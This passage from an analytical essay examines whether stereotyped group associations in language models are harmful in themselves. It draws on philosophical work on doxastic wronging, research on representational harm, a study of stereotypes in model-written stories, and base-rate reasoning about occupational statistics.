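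Unlike the other entries, most of those marked "open" depend on how a particular model behaves. Researchers can test whether a model keeps a stereotype after the prompt contradicts it, whether a group's stereotype appears in passages where it is irrelevant, and whether an assistant that rejects a generalization still uses it in decisions. These results could differ between two models with identical scores on an association test.

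## The argument that the association is harmful in itself

If an assistant disowns a stereotype but still uses it to choose between job candidates, most people would object to the choices. A more sweeping argument objects to the group association itself, whatever the model does with it:

1. Some states of mind wrong or harm the people they are about, even if nobody acts on them.
2. A group association in a model is such a state, or resembles one closely enough.
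3. A group association in a model can therefore be objectionable even if it never affects what the model writes or decides.

Harming someone means making her worse off. Wronging her means violating a claim she has, which may leave the wrongdoer owing her an apology. A burglar who enters an empty house, takes nothing and leaves no trace has wronged the owner but perhaps not harmed her. Philosophers who defend the first premise mostly write about wrongs, while people who study models mostly write about harms.

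Two hypothetical cases separate the association from its effects. In the first, a company trains a language model, saves it on an encrypted drive, never runs it and later destroys the drive. In the second, a landlord writes in his diary that foreigners are dirty, locks the diary away and burns it before anyone reads it. Neither the model nor the diary ever affects anyone, so anyone who objects to either must be objecting to what it contains.

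### Beliefs that wrong people

Some philosophers hold that one person can wrong another just by believing something about them, which they call doxastic wronging. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu defends the idea with the example of Spencer, a waiter who believes that a Black diner in his section will tip worse than the White diners. He cites studies in which Black diners did tip less on average. He says he bears nobody ill will, and Basu accepts that he is sincere.

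People usually explain why a racist belief is morally wrong by saying that it is false or comes from hostility, but neither seems to apply to Spencer. If he still wrongs the diner, then an accurate belief held without malice can wrong someone. The argument about models depends on such cases because a model's associations may match the statistics and don't come from ill will.

One might answer that Spencer wrongs the diner only if he gives worse service. Basu illustrates the appeal of this answer with two police officers, Stella and Stanley, who hear that 92% of the Black residents in their area have open arrest warrants. Each sees a Black resident and believes that this person has a warrant. Stella stops the resident, but Stanley doesn't, because he knows that his colleagues use warrants and fines to raise money for the city. Only Stanley seems to deserve praise, although they believe the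 same thing.

To argue that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it, Basu describes two cases. A hermit in the woods finds an alumni newsletter with a photograph of a man called Sanjeev and concludes that he smells of curry. The belief happens to be true, because Sanjeev recently made curry, but the two will never meet. In a department store, a security guard called Jake believes that a customer, Jada, has stolen the purse she is carrying. He hates his employer, so he treats her just as he would if he thought the purse was hers. Basu thinks that the hermit wrongs Sanjeev and Jake wrongs Jada, because people care about what others believe of them as well as how others treat them.

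Sanjeev will never learn of the hermit's belief, but Basu points out that someone who cheats on a partner wrongs him even if he never finds out. This shows that a person can be wronged without knowing it, but not that a belief alone can wrong someone, since cheating is an action. Basu's case therefore depends on whether readers share her reaction to the examples. She openly asks them to grant that Spencer seems to do wrong, and says she wants only to "make space for the idea that beliefs can wrong". She leaves the question of which beliefs do for later work.

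A common objection is that people can't choose their beliefs and so can't have duties about them. Basu answers that some philosophers think people do control their beliefs, by responding to evidence, while others deny that duties require this kind of control. She also finds it more obvious that Spencer does something wrong than that wrongdoing always requires control.

Beeghly (2021), in *Stereotyping as Discrimination*, reaches a similar conclusion from the meaning of "discrimination". She defines stereotyping an individual as judging that person by real or apparent group membership. An employer does this if he expects a young woman to have a baby within ten years, even if he says nothing and hires her. In one dictionary sense of "discriminate", drawing distinctions between kinds of people, he has discriminated against her in thought. But a parent in an emergency room who takes a person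 in a white coat for a doctor has also discriminated in this sense, so calling something discrimination in this sense doesn't show that it is wrong.

Many definitions of discrimination also require treating people differently. Beeghly observes that treatment doesn't always mean behavior. Law firms that had a policy of not hiring women in the 1950s treated women in a particular way just by having that policy. She argues that stereotyping in thought can also be a form of treatment, and sometimes a wrongful one. In *The Constitutive Claim* (2022), she restates this for thoughts that the thinker hides and never acts on. In *Disrespect, Harm, and Wrongful Stereotyping*, she proposes that stereotyping is wrong when it is disrespectful or causes harm.

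The employer who hires the young woman does her no obvious harm, so if he wrongs her, he does so by disrespecting her. A model clearly distinguishes between groups, but it is much less clear that it can disrespect anyone. The comparison with policies doesn't help the case against the sealed model either, because a policy that a firm drafts and never adopts doesn't treat anyone in any way, and a file that nobody runs seems closer to that draft than to a policy in force.

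### The case against doxastic wrongs

Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, share the intuition behind such examples but think we should resist it. In their main example, you have stopped drinking, a colleague spills wine on your sleeve, and your partner smells it and believes you have started again. You might want an apology for the belief itself. Enoch and Spectre accept that your partner may owe you a chance to explain first, and they don't object to people calling the belief wrong as shorthand for such a failure. But they deny that a belief can wrong anyone apart from the acts and attitudes around it.

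Some of their opponents hold that a belief wrongs someone only if the evidence doesn't justify it, and that a belief needs more evidence to be justified when the moral stakes are high, a claim known as moral encroachment. On this view, your partner needs stronger evidence to believe that you are drinking again than to believe that you are biting your nails again. Enoch and Spectre consider a partner who never quite believes you are drinking again but goes from 10% to 80% confident that you are. You would have much the same complaint as if your partner believed it. Yet it is hard to see why high moral stakes would mean that your partner shouldn't become more confident in response to relevant evidence. If a theory can't explain your complaint in this case, its explanation of why you object to the belief is probably wrong too.

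This objection matters especially for models, because a language model learns something closer to a degree of confidence than to a belief. Someone who accepts that there are doxastic wrongs could answer that a person who believes something stops asking about it, while a person who is 80% confident may keep looking. That might explain why your partner's belief wrongs you and the probability doesn't. But it would also excuse a model that gives "she" a probability of 0.8 after "nurse".

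Other opponents hold that a belief can wrong someone even if the evidence supports it, which is what Spencer's case seems to require. Enoch and Spectre reply that this view puts morality in conflict with rationality, although each is supposed to have the final say on what to believe. They add that it would require people to have the barely coherent thought that the evidence shows a friend behaved shamefully but they refuse on moral grounds to believe it.

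The philosopher Jennifer Saul has warned that accepting such conflicts is politically counterproductive, because it helps people who make unfair complaints about political correctness. If she is right, and if moral considerations can settle what people ought to believe, people may even have a moral duty not to believe the theory itself. Enoch and Spectre don't claim that the conflict or the near-incoherence is conclusive, and a committed defender could accept both as consequences of living in an unjust society.

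Enoch and Spectre also answer Basu's point that people care about what others believe of them. Many people care deeply about whether others find them attractive, but nobody wrongs them by not being attracted to them. Enoch and Spectre admit that the comparison is imperfect, since people may expect an apology for a belief but not for a lack of attraction. Still, it shows that caring about someone's state of mind doesn't by itself create a claim on it.

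Enoch and Spectre's treatment of racial generalizations is the most relevant to group associations. In their example, almost all the guests at a party are White and almost all the catering staff are not, and a guest mistakes a non-White man for a waiter. Basu's *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other* opens with a similar mistake, in which one diner at a conference dinner asks another where his water is. Enoch and Spectre see nothing wrong with believing the statistic about the room, and anyone who wants to change such parties has to believe it. The guest's first mistake is to conclude that this man is probably staff, which assumes that he is typical of the non-White people present. Concluding that he *is* staff is a further mistake. Both conclusions often fail ordinary standards of evidence. Racist attitudes often explain the guest's haste, which makes it natural to feel that the belief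 itself wrongs the man.

Spencer's reasoning has the same gap, since he applies a claim about averages to the person at his table. This weakens Basu's example, though perhaps not fatally, because Spencer could instead claim only that the diner is somewhat more likely to tip badly, and some people would find that offensive too. Begby takes a middle position in *Doxastic Morality* (2018). He doubts that moral norms apply to beliefs independently of norms about evidence, but he credits the other side with insights into how moral and epistemic responsibility interact.

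### Whether a model believes anything about anyone

Even if beliefs can wrong people, a model's associations may not be beliefs. Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, define belief by its function. Roughly, an agent believes something if it tends to reason and act in ways that would be rational if that thing were true. They think programs that make predictions about individuals meet this definition, and that little in their argument would change if these programs had only "belief-like states".

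Ma and Valton's main example is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. It gave a score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman whose record consisted of four juvenile misdemeanors. It gave a 3 to Vernon Prater, a White man whose record included two armed robberies and an attempted one. Ma and Valton agree that a judge who gave Borden a longer sentence because of her score would wrong her, but they disagree about the score itself. One of them finds it very intuitive that the score wronged Borden as soon as the program generated it. The other doesn't find this intuitive if nobody ever acts on the score or learns of it.

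This disagreement is significant because both authors accept that COMPAS has something like beliefs. They report that the arguments for doxastic wronging rest mostly on personal intuitions, and that people's intuitions differ. They also leave open whether the program itself could have wronged Borden, or whether only the people who developed or used it could have.

A model's link between "nurse" and "she" is less like a belief about a person than Borden's score is, because it isn't about any particular nurse. Generalizations can arguably still wrong people. If a teacher believes that girls can't do math, every girl in his class has reason to mind. But the girls mind partly because he is their teacher, just as your partner's suspicion hurts partly because it comes from your partner. A stored file has no relationship with anyone. Basu's hermit shows how the argument might work without relationships,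 but he is arguably the least convincing of her examples. And if people are answerable for their beliefs because they can respond to evidence, that reason doesn't apply to a file.

The landlord's diary shows why it matters whether anyone holds the belief. Basu would presumably say that the landlord wrongs foreigners by what he believes about them, but he would wrong them just as much if he had never kept a diary. If he dies and the diary stays in the locked drawer, the sentences are still there but nobody believes them, and it is hard to name anyone who is still wronging foreigners.

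The argument against the sealed model therefore depends on whether the model is more like the living landlord or the diary he left behind. The landlord still believes that foreigners are dirty while he is asleep, because he would act on that belief when he woke up. The sealed model would likewise write "she" after "nurse" if someone ran it, so Ma and Valton's definition might cover it. But the landlord can wake up by himself, whereas someone has to run the model, just as someone has to read the diary, so the diary seems the closer comparison. If it is, the second premise fails for the sealed model, though it might still hold for an assistant that answers questions about people all day.

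If the company wronged someone in making the model, for example by training it on stolen private letters, the objection would be to what the company did and not to the association.

### Portrayals that do harm without a believer

A critic can avoid these questions by arguing that the harm lies in how a system represents a group, since a system can represent a group badly without believing anything.

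In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many were vague about what bias was and why it was harmful. They say representational harm arises when a system represents some groups less favorably than others, demeans them or fails to recognize that they exist, and they urge researchers to treat this as harmful in its own right. They are contrasting it with allocative harm. In their view, a program that insults a group does harm even if no one in the group loses a job or a loan as a result. This contrast does not directly support the argument that an association is harmful in itself.

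An association that never affects a model's output does not necessarily harm anyone. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to say which of a system's behaviors are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. A model sealed off so that it produces no output has no behavior, so nobody could say whom it harms.

Katzman and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, studied programs that attach descriptive tags to photographs. They distinguish four types of representational harm, including stereotyping and demeaning. Tagging a photograph of a female surgeon "nurse", for example, would stereotype her. They also find that no single measurement corresponds neatly to one type of harm, and that reducing one type can conflict with reducing another. Because the harm depends on what the tag conveys, this approach leaves some room to call a demeaning tag harmful before anyone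 has read it, but offers little basis for objecting to an association that never leads to a tag.

*Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (Chien and Danks, 2024) argues that definitions of this kind concentrate too much on behavior and should include harms to people's thoughts and feelings. A story could then do harm by leaving a reader with a lower opinion of some group, or of herself, even if she never behaves differently. This widens the definition, since no one has to lose anything tangible and the text needn't contain an obvious insult. But it also considerably narrows the argument that the association is harmful in itself, because if the harm is a change in what someone thinks or feels, an association that reaches no one does no harm.

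Kraft and Soulier, in *Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models Are Not Bias-Proof*, object instead to the authority people give to a model's contents. Engineers often try to make language models more accurate by adding facts from sources such as Wikipedia and Wikidata, a database that volunteers edit. Kraft and Soulier argue that engineers tend to treat these facts as neutral, as if it didn't matter who wrote them. Yet most contributors are men, and the sources have their own gaps and stereotypes. The paper cites Alison Adam's older critique of Cyc, a database of common sense. Cyc could not hold contradictory information, so its developers had to decide whose view of the world to include.

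In 2024, Kraft and Soulier compared the language model RoBERTa with two models that added such facts, KEPLER and CoLAKE. On two of three measures, stereotyped associations were on average as probable in these models as in RoBERTa, and gender gaps in performance on knowledge tasks remained. This is evidence that adding facts doesn't remove bias. It doesn't show that the added facts caused the bias, since RoBERTa already had it.

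Kraft and Soulier conclude that calling this material "knowledge" risks perpetuating epistemic injustice, Fricker's term for a wrong done to people as knowers. Contributors who reject a woman's edits out of hostility do her this kind of wrong, and engineers who present the resulting text as objective make it harder to notice. This is one of the few objections that could apply in part to the sealed model, because the exclusion happened before anyone trained it. But the exclusion would have been just as unjust if the company had never built a model. The further wrong of passing off one group's view as everyone's requires someone to present the model as an authority. On this account, the associations would be less objectionable if the developers described them as a record of what certain people wrote.

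### Evidence that portrayals change people

On Chien and Danks's account, it matters whether portrayals of groups change how people think. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Online images amplify gender bias*. They first compared more than a million online images with billions of words of online text, covering 3,495 social categories such as "nurse" and "banker". Gender associations were stronger in the images than in the text. The images also underrepresented women more than the text, public opinion or US census data did.

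They then ran a preregistered experiment on a nationally representative sample of about 450 Americans. They randomly assigned some participants to search Google for images of occupations and others to search for written descriptions. A control group looked up things unrelated to occupations. Participants then rated how strongly they associated occupations with men or women. Those who searched for images gave more strongly gendered ratings than those who searched for text.

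Because participants were randomly assigned to see images, the difference in ratings is good evidence that the kind of material they looked at affected their associations. It is weaker evidence of harm, since someone may associate plumbing with men more strongly after seeing twenty male plumbers without thinking less of women. The experiment also used images from a search engine rather than text from a language model, although it would be surprising if only images had this effect. The participants had looked at the images, so the result supports an objection to showing people skewed portrayals. It provides no evidence about associations that stay inside a model's file, which the argument that associations are harmful in themselves must also cover.

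### Which associations people judge harmful

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) looked for group associations in fiction written by recent models. They asked 23 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, for stories of about 200 words. Each prompt specified a situation, such as going to a job interview, and one fact about the main character, such as being Jewish, and left the rest to the model. With 36 situations and 79 facts, each model wrote 2,844 stories in each of ten languages, for a total of about 650,000 across all models.

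Three other runs of language models, working as an ensemble, then extracted each character's profile across 19 attributes, including age, religion, income and profession. Le Jeune and colleagues counted how often each attribute that a model had supplied went with each one that the prompt had fixed. They kept the pairs that passed a test of statistical significance and had a "lift" of at least 2, where

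$$\text{lift}(a,b) = \frac{P(B=b \mid A=a)}{P(B=b)}$$

In a hypothetical example, 10% of all characters work in finance, but 30% of the characters the prompt specified as Jewish do. The lift is 0.30 / 0.10 = 3, so this pair would be kept if it also passed the significance test.

The procedure yielded 1,580 different associations. Le Jeune and colleagues recruited 247 people in the UK, and each person rated 50 associations on a five-point scale for whether they reinforced a harmful stereotype. About eight people rated each association. Le Jeune and colleagues counted an association as harmful if its median rating was 4 or more, which means that at least half of its raters agreed that it reinforced a harmful stereotype. By this standard, 15% of the associations were harmful.

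Every model produced some associations that counted as harmful, from 20 in MiniMax M2.5 to 45 in Gemini 3 Flash, along with roughly 200 that counted as benign, such as the link between old age and retirement. All 23 models linked non-binary characters with the arts and creative industries, and 12 linked Jewish characters with finance. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The models also rated the associations, and their ratings broadly agreed with human ratings, with a correlation of 0.62. A model can therefore rate a stereotype as harmful and still reproduce it in its stories.

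If group associations were harmful in themselves, the link between old age and retirement would be harmful too. The raters evidently didn't think most of the associations were harmful. A defender could say that ordinary people are not authorities on harm and may have missed it in the other 85%. But this reply is awkward for anyone who also uses Basu's examples, which depend on ordinary reactions about who has wronged whom. It would be odd to trust people's sense that Jake wrongs Jada but dismiss their sense that a retired grandfather in a story harms no one.

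The exact share means less than it seems to, because it depends on the threshold and the attributes that Le Jeune and colleagues chose. An association counts as benign even if three of the eight raters called it harmful, and they describe this threshold as deliberately conservative. Tracking more attributes with obvious connections, such as working on a farm and living in the countryside, would have raised the number of benign associations and lowered the share of harmful ones, without any change in the models.

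Whether an association is judged harmful also depends on who rates it. British raters judged patterns from stories in Arabic, Hindi and Chinese as well as English, although about half of the harmful associations the models produced appeared in at most two of the ten languages. In *WinoQueer-NL*, Beuk and Spanakis (2026) asked Dutch LGBTQ+ people how offensive they found various stereotypes about themselves. The respondents rated "are creative" as not at all offensive, whereas the British raters judged the link between non-binary people and creative work harmful. The two groups answered different questions, and Beuk and Spanakis warn that a stereotype can be harmful without being offensive. Their example is "are survivors", which may impose a particular story on people who don't see their lives that way.

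The argument would be easier to defend if it applied only to associations with demeaning content. It would then fit the ratings better, and also Basu's view, since she doesn't think that every belief about a racial group wrongs someone. But this version gives up the idea that holding a group association is objectionable in itself. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues observed that nothing in the numbers that make up word vectors distinguishes a harmless association from a harmful one. The link between Jews and finance is worse than the link between old age and retirement because of what people have done to Jews while repeating it. This dependence on history is no reason to deny that the link is demeaning, since an insult also depends on history for its force.

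But the ratings don't show that the demeaning associations would be harmful if they stayed hidden. The raters judged whether an association reinforces a harmful stereotype, which can't happen without an audience, and the models had already expressed the associations in stories. A person who asks for one story and gets a Jewish banker can't tell that the model makes Jewish characters bankers three times as often as other characters, because that pattern is visible only across thousands of stories. If portrayals influence people as the image experiment suggests, the pattern could still affect many readers who each see only one story.

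## When a group association counts as accurate

A group association can be accurate to the population, to the text the model learned from, to what people believe, or to the individual the model is describing, and it can be accurate to one of these without being accurate to the others. People who defend an association often start by saying that it is true, pointing out, for example, that most nurses are women. The British raters who looked at associations from models' stories judged whether each one reinforced a harmful stereotype, not whether it was true.

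### Four things to be accurate to

In the earlier example, a model gives "she" a probability of 0.80 after "The nurse said that", which matches its training text. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date* and its companion tables put women's share of registered nurses in the United States at 87.3% in 2025. The other percentages in this comparison are invented.

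| Standard | Share of nurses who are women | Is 0.80 accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 80% of the pronouns are "she" | Yes |
| US population | 87.3% | Somewhat low |
| People's beliefs | 95%, on average, when asked to guess | Much too low |
| One nurse, called David | He is a man | No |

A model trained to predict text will match the population only if the text does, and it might not. For example, novelists and journalists don't write about nurses in proportion to their numbers, old books describe hospitals as they were decades ago, and some writers may mention a nurse's sex mainly when the nurse is a man.

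Which population to use is also unclear. *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (2025) describes an audit in which models from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek were each asked to invent workers in 41 occupations. The researchers compared the workers' race and gender with the Bureau's figures. This makes the US workforce the standard for all four models, although Mistral is French and DeepSeek is Chinese. That is reasonable for American users, but a hospital in a country where half the nurses are men would need a different standard.

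An audit of the people a model invents can only judge them as a set. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 49.8% of maids and housekeeping cleaners in the US are Hispanic. If a model made every housekeeper Hispanic, no single character would be implausible, but the share of Hispanic housekeepers in the set would be about twice the real one.

Sometimes a model should match people's beliefs rather than the facts. A program that predicts how people will answer a survey should reproduce their mistakes, and correcting its associations to fit the census would make its predictions less accurate.

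If a model knows only that someone is a nurse, "she" is the better guess because 87.3% of nurses are women, though it will be wrong for about one nurse in eight. Other evidence can quickly outweigh this base rate. Suppose one in 100 male nurses is called David and only one in 100,000 female nurses is. Before the model has the name, the odds that the nurse is a woman are about 6.9 to 1. The name is 1,000 times as common among the men, so the odds become 6.9 to 1,000, a probability of less than 1%. If the model still writes "she", labor statistics about nurses in general don't justify the choice, because the model had better information about this one.

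### Most nurses are women, but few women are nurses

The statement that 87.3% of nurses are women says little about how likely a given woman is to be a nurse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 163,493,000 employed people in 2025, of whom 86,562,000 were men, which leaves 76,931,000 women. There were 3,528,000 registered nurses. (All these figures are averages over eleven months, because a government shutdown prevented the Bureau from collecting data in October.) So nurses made up 2.16% of all workers, and women made up 47.1%. Bayes' rule turns the first probability around:

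$$P(\text{nurse} \mid \text{woman}) = \frac{P(\text{woman} \mid \text{nurse}) \times P(\text{nurse})}{P(\text{woman})} = \frac{0.873 \times 0.0216}{0.471} \approx 0.040$$

Only about 4% of working women are registered nurses, so a guess that a working woman is a nurse would usually be wrong, even though most nurses are women. The two proportions differ so much because there are far more working women than nurses. Similarly, more than 92% of the people in the Bureau's category for truck drivers and driver/sales workers are men, but fewer than 4% of working men are in it.

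A person's sex is still some evidence about her job. Learning that a worker is a woman nearly doubles the probability that she is a nurse, from 2.2% to 4.0%. But treating her as a probable nurse would be a much bigger mistake than saying the association carries no information.

The cosine between the vectors for "nurse" and "she" is the same whichever word comes first, so it can't correspond to both 87.3% and 4.0%. A model that predicts text has one probability for "she" after "The nurse said that" and another for "nurse" after "She works as a", so it could be right about the pronoun and badly wrong about the job. Anyone checking whether an association is accurate therefore has to say which of the two probabilities they are comparing with the statistics.

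### How a true difference becomes an exaggeration

People often do overestimate how common a group's distinctive members are. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, explain this with an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge how likely something is by how representative it seems. Bordalo and colleagues call a type representative of a group if it is more common in that group than in a comparison group. If π is the share of a group that belongs to type t, G is the group and −G is the comparison group, the representativeness of t for G is

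$$\frac{\pi_{t,G}}{\pi_{t,-G}}$$

Nurses make up 4.00% of working women and 0.52% of working men. The representativeness of nursing for women is the ratio of these shares, about 7.7. For all other jobs combined, the ratio is 96.0% to 99.5%, or about 0.96. Nursing is therefore much more representative of working women than all other jobs combined, even though 24 times as many women work in those other jobs.

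In the theory, people give representative types too much weight when they think about a group. A simple way to illustrate this is to multiply each share by its ratio and then rescale the results to add up to 100%. For women, 4.00% times 7.7 is about 31%, and 96.0% times 0.96 is about 93%. After rescaling, nurses make up about 25% of working women instead of 4%. For men, the same calculation reduces the share of nurses from about one in 190 to about one in 1,500. Someone who thought like this would be right that women are more likely than men to be nurses, but would greatly exaggerate the difference.

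This is what Bordalo and colleagues mean by saying that such stereotypes contain a "kernel of truth". They also find that the distortion is particularly likely when the groups are similar. Suppose that 11% of the people in one town are over 65, compared with 10% in the next town. Being over 65 has a ratio of 1.1 in the first town, while being younger has a ratio of 0.99. If only the most representative type comes to mind, people will think of the first town as old and be wrong about 89% of its residents. If 90% of the first town were over 65, the same stereotype would be wrong about only 10%.

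In a mathematical appendix, Bordalo and colleagues prove that the most representative type for one group is the least representative for the other. When both groups have the same most common type, as the two towns do, that type can therefore be the most representative of only one of them. People would then think of the second town as young, which is true of 90% of its residents, but their picture of the first town would leave out almost everyone who lives there.

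A stereotype can also change with the comparison group. Only about 10% of Irish people have red hair, but that is a much higher share than in the rest of the world, so red hair is representative of the Irish in that comparison. It is much less representative of them compared with the Scots, who also often have red hair. An association can therefore become stronger or weaker in someone's mind while the facts about the group stay the same.

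Le Jeune and colleagues found associations in stories using lift, a similar ratio that compares a group with everyone, including the group itself. This makes a large difference when the group is about half of the population. Among American workers, the lift between women and nursing is about 1.9, below their threshold of 2, while comparing women with men gives a ratio of 7.7. Researchers can tell whether a model exaggerates an association only by comparing the model's ratio with the real one, because the real workforce would also produce high values.

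The theory describes how people think, so it gives little reason to assume that models overweight types in the same way. But a model could learn the exaggeration from its training text. If writers think of nurses too readily when they invent female characters, a model that matched their writing perfectly would also make too many female characters nurses.

### What a stereotype is mostly about

Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, use "representativeness" differently, to mean how much of a stereotype concerns a particular subject. They focus on warmth (friendliness and morality) and competence (ability and assertiveness). The *direction* of a stereotype is whether it makes a group seem, for example, competent or incompetent. Its representativeness for competence is how often competence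 comes up, whether the group seems to have it or lack it.

Americans' views of doctors and nurses illustrate the difference. People asked to rate the two professions on scales give both similarly high marks for warmth and competence. But people asked to list whatever characteristics come to mind mostly use words about competence for doctors and words about warmth for nurses.

Nicolas and Caliskan looked for the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, and in SBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to list the characteristics that American culture associates with many social groups, and scored the answers using dictionaries of trait words. Direction, meaning how positive or negative the words were on a trait, explained only about 5% of the differences in how much the lists concerned warmth, and about 6% for competence. For example, the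 words for "engineer" and "musician" were almost equally positive on competence, but the words for engineers were much more often about competence. In SBERT, direction explained less than 4% of the differences for either trait.

Some examples are less clear. GPT-3.5 Turbo's lists were more often about warmth for women than for men. Nicolas and Caliskan treat the direction of warmth as similar for the two because the difference was not statistically significant, but it was large by the usual convention (d = 1.00), so the test may have had too little data to detect it. When they used surnames instead of group terms, direction explained 37% of the differences for warmth and 27% for competence in GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the two properties were less separate there.

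This work shows how accurate statements can still add up to a skewed picture. Suppose a model describes a female surgeon and a male surgeon as kind and skilled, but spends four sentences on her kindness and one on his. Each sentence might be true, and a researcher who checked only whether the model rated the two surgeons as equally kind would find nothing wrong. Objecting to the imbalance would be close to Munton's complaint about salience, because the objection concerns which truths come up and how often.

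Nicolas and Caliskan asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for *cultural* associations, so they were testing its accuracy about people's beliefs. By that standard it did moderately well. Its direction scores for competence correlated at 0.50 with scores from human answers. This correlation doesn't show whether the groups are as competent as people believe.

### Comparisons with real figures

The best-known comparison with a population comes from the word-vector research. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues introduced a second test, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test, which scores each occupation by how much closer its vector is to female words than to male ones. They compared these scores with official figures for the share of women in each occupation, and compared scores for first names with the share of women among people with each name. The published version reports a correlation of about 0.9 for occupations.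 The draft calls such associations "simply veridical", in contrast to the "problematic" ones about race.

A correlation of 0.9 is impressive for a program that learned only from text. It shows that the vectors put the occupations in roughly the right order, with roughly the right relative spacing, but not that the differences between occupations are the right size. Suppose women make up 20%, 50% and 80% of three occupations and a model's figures are 5%, 50% and 95%. The correlation would be a perfect 1, although the model exaggerates the imbalance in two of the three. Cosine scores also aren't percentages, so nobody can tell from a vector whether it represents nurses as 87% or 99% female.

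In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases in health care* (2024), Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe typical patients with particular diseases, as a medical school might for teaching, and compared the patients' race and sex with the real prevalence of the diseases. GPT-4 often overrepresented the groups stereotypically linked with a disease. The model is now old, but the mistake is easy to make. Suppose a disease is twice as common in a group that makes up 15% of the population as in everyone else. That group would still provide only about 26% of the patients. Someone who always described a patient from that group would be drawing on a real difference, but about three out of four actual patients would be from outside the group.

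A stereotype is harder to compare with the facts when people don't agree on how to measure them, as with intelligence. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) studies age because it has an objective measure. According to US census data, working women and men have not clearly differed in age since 2009, and occupations with more women have not had younger workers. Online images that show women as younger than men therefore don't reflect the workforce.

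Women were younger than men in every collection of images that Guilbeault and colleagues examined. In Google image results for thousands of social categories such as "doctor" or "neighbor", human coders judged the women to be younger on average. The coders might have misjudged women's ages because of makeup or their own stereotypes, so the researchers also used photographs of celebrities whose real ages were known. On the film website IMDb, the women were 6.5 years younger than the men.

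The celebrity photographs also show that data can be accurate about individuals but inaccurate about a group. The recorded age for each woman's photograph was correct. The collection is misleading only if a person or program treats it as a sample of women in general. Guilbeault and colleagues suspect that factors in the entertainment business, such as biased hiring, contribute to the age gap among celebrities.

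The census does not publish ages by both sex and occupation, so Guilbeault and colleagues compared the Google images with census data for whole industries. In sales and management, among others, the age gap between women and men was larger in the images than in the workforce in any year they checked. In production and service work, women were older than men in every one of those years but younger in the images. Comparing industries could hide some real differences between individual occupations. Still, the images of production and service workers do not seem to exaggerate a real difference, because the difference in the census data runs in the opposite direction. At least when compared with the present workforce, not every distorted stereotype contains the kind of truth that Bordalo and colleagues describe.

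Guilbeault and colleagues found the same association in nine language models. In GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, the more strongly a social category was associated with men, the more strongly it was associated with age, with a correlation of 0.87. Yet the model's associations also helped predict the real ages of men and women in different occupations. A model can therefore contain both some accurate information about a population and a systematic distortion of it.

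In June 2024, researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, to write résumés for people with 16 female and 16 male names, matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age people associate with them. It wrote 20 résumés for each name in each of 54 occupations, 34,560 in total. On average, applicants with female names were 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience than those with male names.

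As with the invented housekeepers, any error is in the average, not in a single résumé. The comparison of averages isn't exact either, because women may really be younger than men in some of the 54 occupations. The difference in experience is even harder to judge. Women who leave work for several years to raise children have less experience than men of the same age, and the census figures on age don't reflect this.

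The researchers then had ChatGPT score the résumés. It gave older applicants higher scores, and age raised men's scores more than women's, although young women scored higher than young men. The age the model had made up for an applicant could therefore affect her score.

People share the association to some extent. In an experiment with 459 Americans, Guilbeault and colleagues asked a control group that had not looked at pictures of workers to guess the average age of people in various occupations and whether each occupation was mostly male or mostly female. Participants guessed that workers were about two years younger in the occupations they thought were mostly female. So a model that portrays women as younger may match online text and popular belief but be wrong about the workforce. Developers who call the model accurate because it matches how people write are answering a different question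 from critics who call it inaccurate because it doesn't match the census.

### Applying a true generalization too widely

A generalization can also be accurate about the right population and still mislead people. In *Beyond accuracy* (2019), Munton argues that people who believe a statistic usually also have some idea, often unstated, of where else it would hold. She calls applying the statistic to new cases "projecting" it. Someone can be right about the statistic but wrong about how far to project it.

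Suppose two managers know that 87.3% of American nurses are women. One thinks this depends on who applies to nursing schools, what the job pays and how people talk about it, so she expects the figure to change if they do. The other assumes that women are suited to nursing, and expects the same figure in every country and century. They agree about the statistic, but the second manager will make worse predictions. He might, for example, see no point in advertising a nursing course to men.

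People can make the same mistake with statistics that have nothing to do with social groups. If most of the people who swim at a pool on Tuesday mornings are retired, it doesn't follow that most of the Saturday swimmers are. Munton considers this a strength of her account, because it explains what can be wrong with accurate generalizations about groups without needing a special rule for them.

One could object that the second manager just has another false belief. He has the right percentage but a wrong theory about nurses, so he needs more accurate beliefs. Munton could accept much of this, because her point is that checking the percentage won't reveal the error. Her account has more trouble with people who project a generalization only as far as they should but still seem to do something objectionable. If Spencer, the waiter in Basu's example, correctly thought that his Black customers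 were slightly more likely to tip badly in his restaurant this year, then on Munton's account he would not be projecting the generalization too far. Anyone who thinks he still wrongs those customers needs a different explanation.

Researchers can test a model for projection by changing the circumstances in the prompt. They could ask it to describe nurses in several countries, in a nineteenth-century field hospital, or in a future where most nursing students are men. If about 87% of the nurses it described were women in every case, the model would have learned a true statistic about the United States and applied it to settings it doesn't describe.

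Some correlations are true because people treated a group unjustly. In Basu's example of the two police officers, the 92% figure accurately describes how many Black residents have open warrants. It is a much weaker guide to how many have committed crimes, because it partly reflects how the city raised money. A model that linked these residents with warrants would be accurate, but if it also linked them with dishonesty, it would be inferring more than the figure supports. Similarly, Amazon's recruiting program learned whom the company had hired, which is not the same as who would have been good at the job.

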